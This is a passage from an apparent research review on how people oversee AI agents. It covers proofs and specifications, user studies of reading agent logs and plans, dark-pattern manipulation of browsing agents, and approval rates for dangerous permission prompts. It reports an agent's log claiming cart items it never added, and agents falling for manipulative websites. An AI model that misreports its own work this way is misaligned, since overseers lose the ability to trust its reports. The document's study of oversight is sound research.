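Most users don't have a million comparisons to give their agent. If they ask the agent to write the tests too, it may repeat its misunderstanding. For example, if its code wrongly ignores refunds, its tests may expect refunds to be ignored. General-purpose tools may not help either. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that bugs that break a program's implicit rules rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect.

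### Repeating the work independently

A user without tests can give the same task to several agents and compare the results. *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (2024) used this idea to decide which programs to show a developer. It rated a model's confidence higher when several programs the model wrote for the same request were similar.

Agreement between agents is strong evidence that a result is correct only if the agents fail for different reasons. If two agents each fail 10% of the time independently, at most 1.2% of the results they agree on will be wrong. But suppose 7% of tasks contain an ambiguity that leads both agents to the same wrong answer, and their other failures are independent and produce different wrong answers. Then 7.4% of the results they agree on will be wrong, which is not much better than the 10% from one agent. METR's repeated runs,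 which usually all succeeded or all failed, suggest that shared failures are common.

Disagreement is more useful because it shows the user what to examine. If two billing programs give different totals for a member with a refund, the user knows to check refunds, even without having thought of them before. Using models from different companies, or asking a person to write one version, should make shared mistakes less likely. None of this helps if the request was wrong, since every agent may carry it out faithfully.

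### Machine-checked proofs

A test covers only the inputs somebody tries, but a proof can cover every possible input. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) says he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that a model can produce nonsense without doing harm because the checker will reject an invalid proof.

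The most impressive example comes from mathematics. People needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a version in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Nobody has to read its 13 million lines to know that the theorem follows, but someone still has to confirm that Claude proved the right theorem. Anthropic did this with a program that checked that the theorem's statement matched the one in Lean's standard mathematics library.

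Proofs about software used to take too much work for most projects. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler. AI has greatly reduced that work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

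Those proofs show only that particular test programs won't crash or misuse memory on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of one type of computer, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. A program could pass and still be incorrect, such as a billing program that ignores refunds but doesn't crash.

A program can count as verified when nobody has specified what its result should be. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating verified code. The checker accepted 99.1% of the resulting programs on a standard set of coding problems. Of those, 94.7% included no statement of what the result should be, so the checker had confirmed little more than that the code was well formed and would finish. Another 1.9% had a proof tied to a separate specification.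 The remaining 3.4% stated a requirement within the program, which can be just as meaningful as a separate specification.

A specification can also be too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns zero would meet that specification. In Vempaty and colleagues' system, every proof referred to a separate specification, yet 11% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 15% on another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though the tests can't show that they caused every failure.

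### Checking the goal

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the difficult part. They work for a verification company and have an interest in making this claim, but Vempaty and colleagues' results support it. A specification is usually much shorter than the program, so reading it may seem an easy way for users to check that the agent has understood the goal.

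In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion (a line of code stating what must be true of the result). Participants judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made participants more confident than no explanation did.

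One assertion checked a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The assertion was meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers, so it could reject the right answer if a list contained 2 twice. Testing a list with two equal numbers easily exposes this error, which is hard to spot by reading.

If 90% of an agent's assertions were correct, programmers with these success rates would reject a quarter of the correct ones, and still only 93% of the assertions they accepted would be correct. The assertions in the experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, but newer models' mistakes may be even harder to notice.

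Users may do better if they write down a few cases with known answers before they see the agent's work. For the billing task, a case can be a single line, such as "a $50 charge and a $50 refund should give zero." The person writing it needs to understand billing but not Python, and can't be swayed by code that looks right because they haven't seen it yet. A few cases won't cover everything, and the user may still forget to include refunds. But each case checks the program directly against what the user wants, and the same cases can test the next version.

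## Microsoft's studies of people checking a web agent

Users can also check an agent's work by reading its action log, the record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how well this works with a web-browsing agent. In the two studies that counted caught errors, participants caught just over half of the agent's wrong answers. A clearer log made them faster and more confident but did not help them catch more errors.

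### What Magentic-UI shows its users

All three studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. It first writes a plan in plain English and waits for the user to accept it (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). As it works, one half of the screen lists its actions under the steps of the plan, and the other half shows the browser live. Finished steps collapse into short summaries, and the user can look back at screenshots.

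Magentic-UI lets users edit the plan, pause the agent, take over the browser, answer the agent's questions, approve or refuse risky actions, and ask about the result afterwards. On GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, Magentic-UI running GPT-4o completed 30% of tasks alone and 52% when GPT-4o also simulated a user who had a human-written plan for each task. But that simulated user already knew how to solve the task, whereas real users often have to work out whether anything has gone wrong.

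### Three tasks at once

The first study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before but not this one. They ran three tasks at the same time. The researchers chose these tasks partly because the agent sometimes got them wrong.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
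| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The participant whose pizza order went wrong had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Looking at the cart would have exposed the mistake. The agent writes the log itself, so the log can contain the same errors as the work.

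In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer afterward. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent did not scroll through the website's appetiser section, although the heading was visible. A log has no entry for something the agent never read, so the user has to notice that a step is missing.

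Participants wanted to do other things while the agent worked. Mozannar and colleagues, who appear to describe the same study, report that one participant said watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". When participants came back to a task, many found the log long and repetitive. Some checked only if the final answer looked wrong. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" despite noticing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

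The time an agent takes may be an easier warning sign to check. On WebVoyager, a set of browsing tasks, Magentic-UI took a median of just under two minutes when it succeeded and almost four when it failed, probably because it was trying several approaches.

### Three ways to summarise a log

In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand and linked each to highlighted screenshots:

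- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A short text justified the answer, with citations that opened the evidence.
- A specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
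| Text with citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification helped most, and participants liked it best on average, although it took the longest and they consulted the full log more often with it. One participant preferred it because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. But each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. Chance could also explain a gap of six judgements.

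### Why a sensible process persuades people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The flowchart, which drew the most attention to the process, had the lowest detection rate.

A sensible process is weak evidence that an answer is right if wrong answers usually come from sensible processes too. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and its log looks sensible for 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. A sensible log should then raise a user's estimate that the answer is right from 50% to only 54%. If just 20% of wrong answers had sensible logs, the estimate should rise to 83%. The aquarium task resembles the first case. Looking up the prices, multiplying by four visits and comparing the total with the cost of annual passes is a good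 plan, but one invented price makes the answer wrong.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how explanations persuade people who can't check an AI's answer. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. They split the participants into five groups of 25 and showed each group a different kind of explanation. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy figures they published.

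| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only weakly, because acceptance rose mostly for right answers. People rejected wrong answers most often when they saw arguments on both sides, but only about six percentage points more often than with no explanation. With roughly 100 wrong answers per group, that difference could be chance.

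### A faster interface and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full log. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant it had not found enough information, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement. The researchers added these marks by hand and followed the agent's reasoning, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it.

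Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from Magentic-UI running GPT-5, four with a version of the original log and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original log | New interface | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
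| Average confidence when participants missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g expresses the size of an effect in standard deviations, which measure how much results vary. If the results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.65 means that in about 68% of random pairs, the error caught with the new interface would take less time than the one caught with the original log. An effect of 0.85 means that someone who missed an error with the new interface would be more confident than someone who missed one with the original log about 73% of the time. The corresponding figure for accuracy is 55%, where 50% would mean no difference. With only 12 participants, the intervals are wide. The gain in speed could be zero, and the rise in confidence could be negligible or very large.

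Participants made two more correct judgements with the new interface because they rejected no right answers, whereas they rejected two with the original log. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. In the earlier example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, a user who caught failures at that rate, 54%, would gain $34 per task by delegating, less than the $40 from doing the task by hand.

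Participants' confidence also became a worse guide to whether the answers they accepted were right. With the original log, their confidence averaged 5.05 when they rightly accepted an answer and 3.64 when they wrongly accepted one, so doubt was a good reason to look again. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. The researchers suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. A user can avoid the problem by treating a tick as the agent's claim and opening the evidence behind it.

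Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. They also knew their job was to judge the answer, and some expected to check less in everyday life, so the catch rate at work could be lower than 54%.

### When the idea of a correct answer changes

Some apparent mistakes happen because users change their minds. In the first study, people added food to their orders after seeing the menu, and the researchers judged the results against the revised request. One participant asked for all the tuna recipes and noticed that the agent had returned five of six, but called this "probably good enough".

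The aquarium charged different prices on different days. Three participants noticed this and wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. The task has no single right answer until a user chooses a calculation, and the agent's chance of success depends on that choice.

Agents often make such choices without asking. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington when it calculated savings at the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page. For the aquarium, where residents had to tick a box to see their price, it assumed that the family lived outside the state. In both cases, it used a price that was easy to find. Only two participants in the first study noticed the aquarium assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other by watching at the right moment.

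A list of assumptions can show users these choices without interrupting them for each one. Participants in the second study praised the lists, and two used them to find errors. Users can also write down their requirements before they see the result. If they change a requirement later, they will know whether they have learned something about what they want or have lowered their standard to fit what the agent produced.

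### Would people catch more errors with newer agents?

Magentic-UI was much less reliable than today's agents. In mid-2025 it answered only 27.6% of questions correctly on AssistantBench, the source of many of the researchers' tasks. Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* lists scores of 18% to 30% for several models from early 2025 on another web benchmark. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* reports more than 90% on the same benchmark for its largest new browsing model, although the test conditions differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its model scores 72.6% on harder computer tasks that take the agent about 40 minutes each.

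When an agent makes fewer errors, users accept fewer wrong answers, even if they are no better at checking. With the new interface in the third study, 11 of the 35 answers that participants accepted were wrong (31%). If an agent failed at 10% of tasks and users missed the same share of failures as these participants did, about 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. However, people may miss a larger share when failures are rare, as they do in vigilance experiments.

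MagenticLite, the successor to Magentic-UI, still shows the agent's actions and lets users take over. Microsoft redesigned the browser and chat views after further user studies, but its announcement gives no figures on how many errors users catch with the new views.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people who watched an agent use websites containing "dark patterns", which are designs that steer visitors into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. The lead authors were at the University of Notre Dame, and several co-authors were at Northeastern University. The researchers built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video websites, each with one dark pattern.

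Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other eight. They could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement. On average, they avoided 72% of the tricks when working alone and 85% when watching. Watching led to better results for ten tricks, the same for four and worse for two. Tran writes in the Northeastern article *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online* that supervisors fell for tricks more often, which these figures contradict.

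Much of this success was probably due to Operator itself. In an earlier test, it avoided 11 of the tricks without help and stopped to ask the user at the other five, so a supervisor usually only had to let it continue.

| Trick | Avoided alone | Avoided while watching Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
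| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each figure comes from only 10 to 12 people, and the apparent decline for registration is the difference between four of ten and three of twelve. Still, supervisors missed most of the disguised information and unnecessary registrations, even when the agent stopped to ask. Some participants thought it was normal for a website to require an account.

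People often avoided a trick without recognising it. They stopped the task because the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Stopping protected them from the trick but could leave the task unfinished, which the avoidance rates don't reflect.

People also noticed less when they watched the agent work. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they watched, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices, and eight said they switched back and forth between its written plan and the browser. Users would have more to judge if the agent showed them the main alternatives before choosing a product.

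Operator's good record may not extend to other agents or websites. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested agents on 600 websites with AI-generated tricks and 100 tasks copied from real websites. The tricks worked on an agent running GPT-5 in about 70% of tasks on both sets, compared with 31% to 33% for people. The same agent completed all the generated tasks when the researchers removed the tricks. Larger models, and models that reasoned more before acting, were more susceptible. Users who judge an agent by its shopping on honest websites could therefore badly overestimate how well it will do on manipulative ones.

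## The Plan-Then-Execute study and the measurement of appropriate reliance

Magentic-UI shows users a plan and waits for them to accept it, which helps only if they can tell a good plan from a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks. Participants trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones. Letting them edit the plan or correct the agent as it worked did not make their trust more accurate.

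### Six everyday tasks

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. It wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as booking a flight. The actions were simulated, so they involved no real money, but participants earned five pence for each good plan and each correct result. One group had to accept whatever the agent did. Of the other three, one could edit the plan, one could correct the agent's actions, and one could do both.

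At each stage, participants said whether they trusted the agent to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust in the plan as calibrated if a participant trusted one with the top quality score or distrusted one with a lower score. They counted trust in the execution as calibrated if a participant trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one.

| Task | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result without user involvement | Correct result with user involvement in both stages |
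|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

The 63 people who could not change anything trusted, on average, 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones. In every group, trust in the plans was calibrated about half the time, which is the score someone would get by trusting all six plans.

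The score for plans has a weakness, because participants predicted the outcome but the researchers compared their answers with the quality of the plan. The credit card plan was flawed, so anyone who trusted it was marked wrong, yet without user involvement the agent still got the right result 78% of the time. The plan for Japan was sound, so anyone who trusted it was marked right, but the agent then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

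The execution score avoids this problem. It averaged 64%, compared with 52% for trusting every result, so seeing the result helped a little. But at least 57% of the group without any control trusted a wrong result for the trip to Japan. Participants with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging results (a rank correlation of −0.20).

### Why the flawed plans looked sound

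The currency plan mentioned both transactions the user had asked for, buying euros and selling dollars, but put them under one main step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained this rule, but a participant who only compared the plan with the request would have found nothing missing. The credit card plan left out a search for the full card number, and the repair plan ended with an extra step that none of the agent's tools could carry out.

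"Plan-Then-Execute" suggests that people trusted these plans because they were clear, well organised and covered most of the request. One participant wrote that "the plans look nice". The explanation is plausible, but the experiment included no plans that looked bad, so it can't show how much appearance mattered.

Of the 121 participants who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits fixed the currency plan in some cases but damaged plans that had been sound. For the alarms, the agent succeeded 89–95% of the time with its own plan and 75–82% of the time when users could edit it. Correcting the agent during execution raised the success rate for the trip to Japan from about 5% to 22%. Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54% of the time with no user involvement and 56% of the time when users were involved in both planning and execution. Involvement also made the work more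 demanding and participants less confident.

The study's success rates are no guide to current agents, because GPT-3.5 is long out of date and few of today's agents are limited to one action per step. But users will probably still have to judge plans without knowing how the agent will carry them out.

### Two measures for advice

Researchers have mostly studied reliance on advice, where an AI suggests an answer and a person makes the final decision. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that are now common. For both, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer.

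- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person keeps their own answer.

Suppose an accountant judges whether each of 20 expense claims follows company rules, with advice from an AI.

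| Accountant's first answer | AI's advice | Claims | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is four out of five, or 80%. Her relative self-reliance is one out of four, or 25%. She takes good advice but rarely resists bad advice. Her accuracy doesn't show this, because her number of right answers still rises from 12 to 13.

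Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, since nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. If the accountant's score included these cases, she would appear to have followed wrong advice six times, but in three of those six she had already made the same mistake.

Researchers need both measures because someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who ignores it scores the reverse. A change to the system can also improve one measure and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at accepting correct advice and worse at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points overall.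 But participants corrected wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, so the gain did not come from correcting more of the AI's mistakes.

### Comparing users with the best they could have done

A person can score below 100% without reasoning badly, because they may not have had enough information to tell which answer was right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's own answer and the AI's advice, and chooses whichever answer has the higher expected payoff.

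In the invented example, the accountant and the AI disagree about nine claims. Suppose that the only useful clue is whether a claim is in a foreign currency and that these proportions hold in the long run.

| Claims on which they disagree | AI right | Accountant right |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 4 | 1 |
| Foreign currency | 1 | 3 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on domestic claims and the accountant on foreign ones. This gets seven of the nine disagreements right, plus the eight claims on which both were right, for a total of 15 out of 20. Perfect hindsight would give 17, but it would be unfair to expect that of the accountant. Always following the AI gets 13, the same as she gets by choosing between its answers and her own, so she gains nothing from being able to choose.

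The framework can also separate two causes of her loss. She followed the AI in seven disagreements, whereas the ideal decision-maker would do so in five. Someone who had to follow it seven times could still choose the best seven, namely all five domestic claims and two of the foreign ones, and would get 14 claims right on average. If R is the best possible score, Rₘ is the best score for someone who follows the AI as often as the user does, B is the user's score and R₀ is the better of always following the AI and never following it, then

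reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

For the accountant, these are (15 − 14) / 2 and (14 − 13) / 2, so half her loss comes from following the AI too often and half from following it on the wrong claims.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that used questions from a law school admission test. Participants followed the AI too often, but this caused very little of their loss in performance. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Telling those participants to trust the AI less would have done little good, because they needed to know which of its answers to doubt.

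An AI's stated confidence can help with this if it is accurate. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people logic puzzles and found that well-calibrated confidence scores improved their accuracy by 20%. Poorly calibrated scores improved it by 2%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

### Why these measures don't fit agents

The user of an agent seldom has a first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which asked people to decide before seeing the AI's advice. All the approaches in the review also assume that a person makes the final decision. Someone who tells an agent to book a flight hasn't chosen one yet, and having to choose first would defeat much of the purpose of delegating. Researchers can't calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance without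 the user's first answer.

An agent's steps also depend on one another. In the trip to Japan, the agent chose the wrong itinerary and then booked hotels to match it. If researchers counted each action as a separate piece of advice, a user who missed one mistake would appear to have missed two. Users may also be unable to fix a problem they notice late. Participants who noticed during the currency task that a transaction was missing could not add a step to the plan, so a wrong result doesn't prove that they trusted the agent.

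The standard measures don't count the time spent checking. The accountant could score 100% on both by investigating every claim from scratch, but then she would have no use for the AI. He and colleagues expected their study to take 30 minutes and paid participants for another ten if they worked on both the plan and its execution. A gain of two percentage points in success would rarely justify that much extra work.

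Finally, the standard measures count every failure equally. Two users who each reject three of an agent's four mistakes get the same score, even if one accepts an alarm set for the wrong hour and the other accepts a mistaken payment of $12,000. The measures leave out both the loss from a failure and the effort of checking, which are part of the rule for deciding when to delegate.

Guo and colleagues' framework can handle unequal losses because it scores payoffs, and researchers could deduct something from those payoffs for the effort of checking. But it needs the person's own answer to each question, and it treats the questions as separate. Researchers who study agents have instead tried to measure particular decisions and outcomes.

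### Delegating and adopting

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both delegation, which means letting an AI act before seeing what it will do, and adoption, which means using its answer after seeing it. The study examined both in the same people, using a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, and recorded 387 decisions about delegating and 1,440 about adopting.

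In one part of each game, any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it. A correct answer earned ten points, while a wrong one could lose the team five points and prevent anyone on it from answering that question again. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game, so leaving it unmuted meant delegating to it. In the other part, teams agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs and then gave a final answer.

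Gor and colleagues compared the teams' muting decisions with those of an imaginary team that knew every question and every AI answer in advance. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and the teams captured 79% of the largest possible gain. But 73% of their decisions to mute came too late, often after the AI had lost points. Some delay was unavoidable, because real teams had to see an AI fail before they had a reason to mute it. A fairer benchmark would have used only what the teams knew at the time, like that of Guo and colleagues.

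Teams were very good at adopting correct suggestions. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. In the published version of the study, Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion and that wrong suggestions misled them in 1.5% of cases. Experienced players can probably recognise many correct answers that they couldn't recall. A user who lets an agent send a message or make a payment doesn't get a chance to judge the action before it takes effect.

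When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team rejected the correct alternative 60.7% of the time. The AIs' stated confidence was barely better than chance at showing who was right when people and AIs disagreed.

The tournament can't establish that people are generally worse at delegating than at adopting, because the researchers judged the two decisions by different standards. Its questions were also designed to expose AI's weaknesses, and players saw within seconds whether an AI's answer was right, which users of agents often can't do.

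### Delegation regret

A user can be unhappy with an agent even when it does the task well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) use "delegation regret" for cases where an agent goes beyond what its user would have authorised, whether or not it makes a mistake. They asked 20 computer science students to do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can handle files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated, among other things, the result, their trust in the agent, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

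Students trusted the agent least when it sent an email to a professor (3.10 out of 5), and this was also the task where they most wanted to give approval (4.65). They objected when the agent acted without showing them what it was about to do, even if they rated the outcome a success, so a measure based only on correct results would miss these objections.

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that students cared more about whether an action was irreversible and visible to others than about how much was at stake. They base this partly on a higher-stakes task, in which the agent checked whether an assignment was ready to submit and students did not withdraw their trust as they had in the email task. But the agent did not submit the assignment, so the email task was the only one in which it did something the student could not undo. The study therefore can't separate the effects of irreversibility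 and visibility, or show how students would react to an agent that submitted the wrong file.

### What people do when they can choose

People may say they want control over risky actions and still delegate them. *Delegating or Doing?* reports an experiment in which 73 students managed posts and user accounts on a website. One group used only the ordinary interface, another could also give tasks to an AI assistant, and a third was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The researchers counted messages to the assistant as a rough measure of reliance.

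Students did not use the assistant significantly less for deleting things than for looking them up, but they had little reason to fear a deletion because the website existed only for the experiment. The assistant saved clicks and scrolling but no time. Differences between people accounted for about half the variation in its use, which suggests that some people delegate much more than others whatever the task. An average can therefore hide a few users who delegate almost everything.

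Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, compared what people said about delegation with what they did. They gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists the same coding agent and 30 minutes for a data science task that a large US company had used in hiring. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, but the data did not record who had left.

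Left to itself, the agent invented a label for "likely to leave" from some of the data and then predicted that label from the same data. The model appeared to be at least 90% accurate but was useless for predicting who would leave. Eleven of the 20 participants submitted work with this flaw, even though the instructions pointed out the gap in the data.

Ma and colleagues separately judged how much of the task people completed, whether the work was valid and how well they understood it. People who delegated more completed more of the task than those who stayed involved, but their solutions were more often invalid and they understood the work less well. If the study had measured only completion, the people who delegated most would have ranked first.

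Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Those who trusted the agent more were more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. Similarly, participants in the experiment with hidden defects were usually confident about the defects they missed.

The sample is small, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses. Novices delegated more than experts, so lack of knowledge may explain some of the invalid work. Participants also had less time than the several days the company had given job applicants, which favoured delegation. With more time, some might have finished the task and noticed that the model was predicting its own label.

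## Permission prompts, checkpoints and undo

Developers can build agents that let users stop a mistake before it happens or reverse it afterwards. The simplest design is a permission prompt before every risky action. Claude Code originally worked this way and asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of the prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

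### Why people stop reading prompts

Suppose an agent shows 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 concerns a dangerous action, so a dangerous prompt appears about once every ten working days. If each prompt takes 15 seconds to read properly, the user spends more than four hours reading for each dangerous one. A user who clicks "approve" without reading makes the right choice 99.9% of the time and has a 37% chance of getting through ten days without approving anything dangerous. Users will probably become habituated, because the prompts look alike and careful reading rarely changes the answer from yes.

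However, a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of the prompts in this example, a larger share than Claude Code's users accept. OpenAI's Codex has an automatic reviewer that examines each request to act outside a restricted area. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approves about 99% of these requests, yet it refused 90.3% of the overeager actions in a test with artificial cases.

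Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate is high enough to suggest that many users click by reflex. It points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. They evidently don't agree to everything, but plans may deserve rejection more often than permission prompts do, since a user can dislike a plan that is safe. To find out how carefully people read prompts, researchers have to include some dangerous ones and count how many people refuse them.

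### Two tests with dangerous commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue during the session can't be the main problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work. Others may not have understood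 the command, or may not have worried about it because the test environment held none of their own files.

People did much better in a browser game in which they approved or refused a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The game's creator analysed more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*.

| Kind of dangerous command | Share that players approved |
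|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as erasing a whole disk | 11.7% |
| Making lasting changes to the computer's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data to strangers or running unknown code | 33.4% |
| Going beyond the task, such as reading credentials | 35.0% |

About 34% of the commands in the game were dangerous, and players knew to look for threats, so their success is weak evidence of how many dangerous commands people catch at work. But the contrast with Anthropic's testers suggests that people can recognise many dangerous commands when they expect them. The commands and participants also differed, so the rarity of danger may explain only part of the gap.

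Players' alertness also led them to refuse harmless commands. They blocked 45% of requests to delete a program's build output, a routine step that loses nothing of value. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

Players approved the command they missed most often 64.7% of the time. It ran a script with an ordinary name, and the script's contents appeared only in the history above the prompt. A user who reads only the command can't tell what such a script will do.

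### Auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, replaces most prompts with automatic decisions:

- Actions that change nothing, such as reading and searching files, go ahead.
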